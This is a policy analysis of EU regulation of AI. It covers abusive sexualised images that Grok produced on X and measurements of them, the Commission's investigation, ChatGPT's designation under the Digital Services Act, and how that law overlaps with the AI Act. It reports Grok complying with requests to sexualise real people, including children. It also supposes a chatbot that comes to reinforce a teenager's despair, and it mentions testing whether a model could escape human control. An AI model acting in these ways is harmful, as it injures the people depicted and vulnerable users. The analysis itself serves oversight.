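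The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes these as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates the estimate, since some of the images may not meet a legal definition of abuse material. On 15 January, 29% of the sampled images of children were still on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that even after X removed a post, people could open the image through its direct address.

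X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January. A week later it said Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then ignored most requests to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's separate app and website.

### Four steps become one

People could make fake nude images long before Grok. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes how connecting Grok to a social network removed most of the effort.

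| Step | With a separate tool | With Grok on X |
|---|---|---|
| Find a tool | Look for a specialised app, website or model | Tag Grok in a reply |
| Obtain a photograph | Find one and upload it | Use one already on X, or attach one |
| Make the image | Generate it in private | Grok generates it in public |
| Distribute it | Post it somewhere else | Grok's reply is already a post |

A woman could now find the altered picture under her own post, where her followers could see it too. Each public request also showed other users what edits Grok would make. That may have encouraged them to make similar requests, although image editing was a new feature that month and would have attracted some users anyway.

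X may also have benefited commercially. On 6 January its head of product announced, without mentioning the images, that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. If the images contributed to that surge, X's measure of success rose along with the harm, much as wrongful recoveries improved the Dutch tax authority's figures.

A capability test could have shown that Grok would generate images of real people in bikinis. To foresee that it would produce millions of them, X would also have had to consider the public replies, the supply of photographs and the influence of popular accounts.

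Fontana and colleagues measured how often Grok still made sexualised images of real people after the restrictions. They collected about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and analysed the 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these. A human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041, someone had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. Excluding the 57 cases in which the requester claimed to be the person pictured lowers the share to 2.94%.

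The true share could be higher, because the researchers could no longer retrieve the images from another 1,436 conversations, some of which X may have removed. If all of those were abusive, the share would be 5.8%. The January estimates included any sexualised image, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted specific requests that Grok had fulfilled, so comparing the two doesn't show how far abuse fell.

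About 86% of the confirmed conversations targeted one person, and 81% of targets appeared to be women. The AI model classified 23% of targets as private individuals, but this figure is rough because the model identified people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time in a checked sample.

Many requests asked for small changes, such as opening a shirt or making a dress transparent. A filter that only blocks the word "undress" would miss these, so Fontana and colleagues recommend safeguards based on the whole conversation. X could also suspend repeat offenders. Only 839 users made the confirmed requests, and the 170 who did so more than once accounted for 56% of the cases, so suspensions could prevent much of the abuse, at least until those users opened new accounts. A developer who tested only the model would have no reason to think of this measure.

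### What X had to assess

The European Commission opened an investigation into X on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service in the EU, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to physical and mental well-being. It is also examining whether X carried out a separate assessment before launching the functions and sent it to the Commission (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission has extended an existing investigation of X's recommender systems to cover the company's planned switch to a Grok-based system (SCL, *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*).

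The question about the earlier assessment should be easier to settle, because investigators can check whether and when X sent a report. They would still have to show that the functions were likely to have a critical impact on the platform's risks, since the duty to assess before launch applies only to such functions.

Grok has been part of X since December 2024, yet Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned or assessed it as a risk. Vergnolle studied the corporate and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a "related system", which Article 34 also covers, though X could argue that it is a separate service. Vergnolle's conclusion seems right for Grok's public account, whose answers are posts on X, but is less obvious for the standalone app.

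X's reports also rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and treated protecting minors mainly as a matter of age checks and access to the platform. Those checks could not have protected a child who never used X but whose photograph someone else uploaded.

The investigation had produced no decision by 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. Barmann (2026) reports in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* that in November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued over the images.

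New bans in the AI Act took effect on 2 December (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*). They cover AI systems intended to produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The text negotiators agreed in May also covered systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such images (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026).

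Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best answer while the Commission has not yet enforced the existing ones. But the bans can cover small apps that have no duties under the systemic-risk rules, and regulators can enforce them without proving that a company misjudged its risks. Regulators will still need to consider the setting when they decide which safety measures are reasonable, because a filter that is adequate for a private drawing tool may be inadequate for a tool that replies publicly to strangers' photographs.

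### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. Search Engine Journal puts the average at 159.1 million for the six months to March, about three and a half times the legal threshold. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties that come with designation, including its first assessment of systemic risks, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

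The Digital Services Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. The Commission considers ChatGPT a hybrid service that meets this definition because it answers questions partly by searching the web. A Commission source said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been built into a social network, as Grok is (Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*).

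Before the designation, *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argued for treating ChatGPT as a search engine. It cites recital 119 of the AI Act, which describes a chatbot that searches websites and combines the results in one answer. Some publishers block ChatGPT's search from their pages, but Google does not index the whole web either.

They also argue that ChatGPT acts like a search engine when it answers from its training data, because it meets the same need for information. This is harder to reconcile with the legal definition, because the model has not searched any websites, even if its answer is just as useful.

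Their article also covers custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users adapt for particular purposes. These resemble content on a platform, so Lorente and Gardhouse want OpenAI to assess the risks of both kinds of service. Nobody outside the company knows how many people use custom GPTs.

### Which conversations count

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the first risk assessment must cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare it with the Commission's designation of Snapchat, which covers the social network but not the messaging service. That comparison could help OpenAI argue that ordinary chat falls outside the duty to assess risk.

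Vermeulen and Lemoine, however, suggest that the chat function may be a "related system", the category that Vergnolle applies to Grok. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT uses search for 46% of queries, so an assessment limited to search could miss more than half of them. Such an assessment would also split single conversations. For example, a student might ask ChatGPT to look up an exam date and then spend an hour describing a fear of failing, without any further search.

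Even a narrow assessment would have to examine how ChatGPT chooses and ranks its sources, which can affect elections, public health and the visibility of news publishers. OpenAI must also assess its advertising system and publish an archive of advertisements. It announced plans to sell advertisements in ChatGPT across Europe weeks before the designation. Independent researchers will be able to request data. Vermeulen and Lemoine cite AlgorithmWatch, which is using the same right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

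### Two laws for one service

OpenAI has duties under the Digital Services Act as the provider of a search engine and under the AI Act as the provider of general-purpose models. Both laws use the term "systemic risk", but with different meanings.

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act and its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Provider of a designated service with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Provider of a model with high-impact capabilities |
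| What it assesses | The service, related systems and the way people use them | The model, including foreseeable technical surroundings |
| Which risks count | Anything in four broad groups | Large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models |
| Main evidence | Data on the particular service | Model tests, risk scenarios and information from after release |
| Outside checks | A yearly independent audit, and data for researchers | Access to the model for independent evaluators, under the Code |
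| What the public sees | Risk assessments and audits | Summaries, where necessary |

The abuse on X clearly belongs in the first column. Its place in the second is doubtful, even though the Code lists such images among its examples, because people were making them with less advanced models years ago. Theft of a model's parameters fits the second column better than the first, because the AI Act requires protection against it and the service's users may never be involved.

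Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, draw on the history of systemic risk in finance to criticise the AI Act for tying the concept to the abilities of single models. They propose four levels at which systemic risk can arise:

- one model that many organisations depend on
- several models that fail in similar ways
- a model built into a large platform
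- a model built into an institution such as a police force

They call Grok on X "a nearly perfect example" of a model built into a platform and conclude that the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. They are probably right about this kind of harm, but a broad definition of systemic risk has little effect if a company leaves the product out of its assessment, as Vergnolle found X had done.

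### Recital 118 and its exception

Recital 118 of the AI Act addresses some of this overlap. According to CMPF, a research centre on media freedom, it lets regulators presume that a company building AI into a very large platform or search engine meets the relevant AI Act requirements if it complies with the risk-management rules of the Digital Services Act. The exception is for additional risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover.

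The presumption could spare OpenAI from analysing the same election risk twice. However, it appears in a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but is not binding, so it cannot cancel the duties in Article 55. It also has practical limits.

The presumption depends on compliance with the Digital Services Act, so X should not be able to rely on it for Grok if it never assessed Grok under that law. An assessment of ChatGPT also reveals little about the products that a hospital or a games company builds with the same model, so the presumption makes sense for the model inside ChatGPT but not for every other use of it.

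The exception further limits how much work the presumption spares OpenAI. The company cannot know whether its model poses additional risks unless it looks for them, for example by testing whether the model could escape human control during internal use. It therefore still has to do most of the risk identification that the AI Act requires. The presumption mainly lets it avoid repeating the analysis of risks that both laws cover.

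### An invented example: a distressed teenager

Suppose a 15-year-old talks to a chatbot every night about feeling worthless. At first the chatbot suggests speaking to a parent or a doctor, but after several weeks it starts to agree that nobody else understands. The conversations involve no web searches.

In this invented service, 10,000 distressed teenagers each receive 200 replies a month, and 0.5% of replies are harmful, for example by discouraging the teenager from seeking help. If each reply independently has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, a teenager has a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of receiving at least one harmful reply in a month.

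| Version of the service | Chance of at least one harmful reply | Teenagers affected |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 63% | 6,330 |
| Harmful replies halved to 0.25% | 39% | 3,940 |
| Each conversation ends after 20 replies, and the teenager stops for the month | 10% | 950 |
| Each conversation ends after 20 replies, but the teenager starts ten conversations | 63% | 6,330 |

A developer can estimate the 0.5% by testing the model, but needs the service's records to find out how many replies teenagers receive and whether they start again after a conversation ends. The assumption that replies are independent is doubtful because a chatbot that has begun to agree with a teenager's despair may continue to do so. Fewer teenagers would then be affected, but each would receive more harmful replies. The developer would have to test long conversations to find out whether this happens.

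Under the Digital Services Act, harm to minors and to mental well-being clearly counts as a risk. The provider would have to examine the chatbot's design and how teenagers use it. The Commission has already criticised TikTok for ignoring night-time use, so it could reasonably expect figures on late-night conversations. Possible measures include age checks, breaks, and referral to a person who can help. The provider would publish its assessment, and an auditor would check its compliance. All of this applies only if the designation covers ordinary chat.

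Under the AI Act, the provider would first decide whether the risk was systemic. The Code's compulsory category of harmful manipulation doesn't fit well, because nobody is trying to influence this teenager. The provider could include the risk as a threat to mental health, or exclude it because older models also encouraged dependence. If it included the risk, it would test the model and could retrain it. Retraining would also help teenagers who use the same model through other companies' apps.

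The risk from the nightly conversations could therefore be missing from both assessments. The company could limit its Digital Services Act assessment to search and decide under the AI Act that dependence is not specific to advanced models, and it could defend each decision separately. The rule that chatbots must tell users they are AI, which took effect in August, would not help much, because the teenager already knows the chatbot is an AI.

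Requiring OpenAI to assess the risks of ordinary chat would not help users of a small companion app, such as the one for bereaved people, because the app is far below the Digital Services Act's user threshold.

### Proposals for joining the two laws

Vergnolle wants the Commission to use the Grok investigation to define "related systems" and clarify that platforms cannot leave out integrated services as they please. This would close the gap over ordinary chat without new legislation, if the definition covered chatbots as well as social networks.

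Hacker and colleagues propose broader assessments of systemic risk, closer coordination between the two laws and explicit attention to collective harms, which are greater than the sum of their effects on individuals. If many women stopped posting photographs because strangers could alter them, public conversation on X would suffer even for people who weren't targeted, and an assessor who only counted abusive images would miss that harm.

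CMPF suggests that future codes of practice explain how the two laws interact. It also suggests that the Commission consider classifying recommender systems as high-risk under the AI Act, which would subject them to stricter requirements.

The main objection is the burden on companies. Hacker and colleagues cite critics who warn that overlapping laws could lead to duplicate or conflicting risk assessments and hold back innovation. The concern is reasonable, but companies could use much of the same evidence for both laws. OpenAI could test long conversations once and use the results for both, adding data on teenagers' habits for the Digital Services Act and data on the model's other uses for the AI Act. The Commission enforces both sets of systemic-risk rules, so it could accept the same evidence under each.

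Assessments could draw on the same evidence and still reach different conclusions. Hacker and colleagues also describe a "convergence problem", in which computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers can all have good reasons for modelling the same risk in incompatible ways. A company might correctly find that teenage dependence is a serious risk of its service, but that this risk is not specific to advanced models. If the assessments were coordinated, the company could at least be required to explain both findings together, so that a regulator could see whether either assessment had left out the risk.

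The objection about burden applies more strongly to classifying recommender systems as high-risk. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess these systems, and a new classification could add more requirements without resolving whether ChatGPT's assessment must include ordinary conversations.
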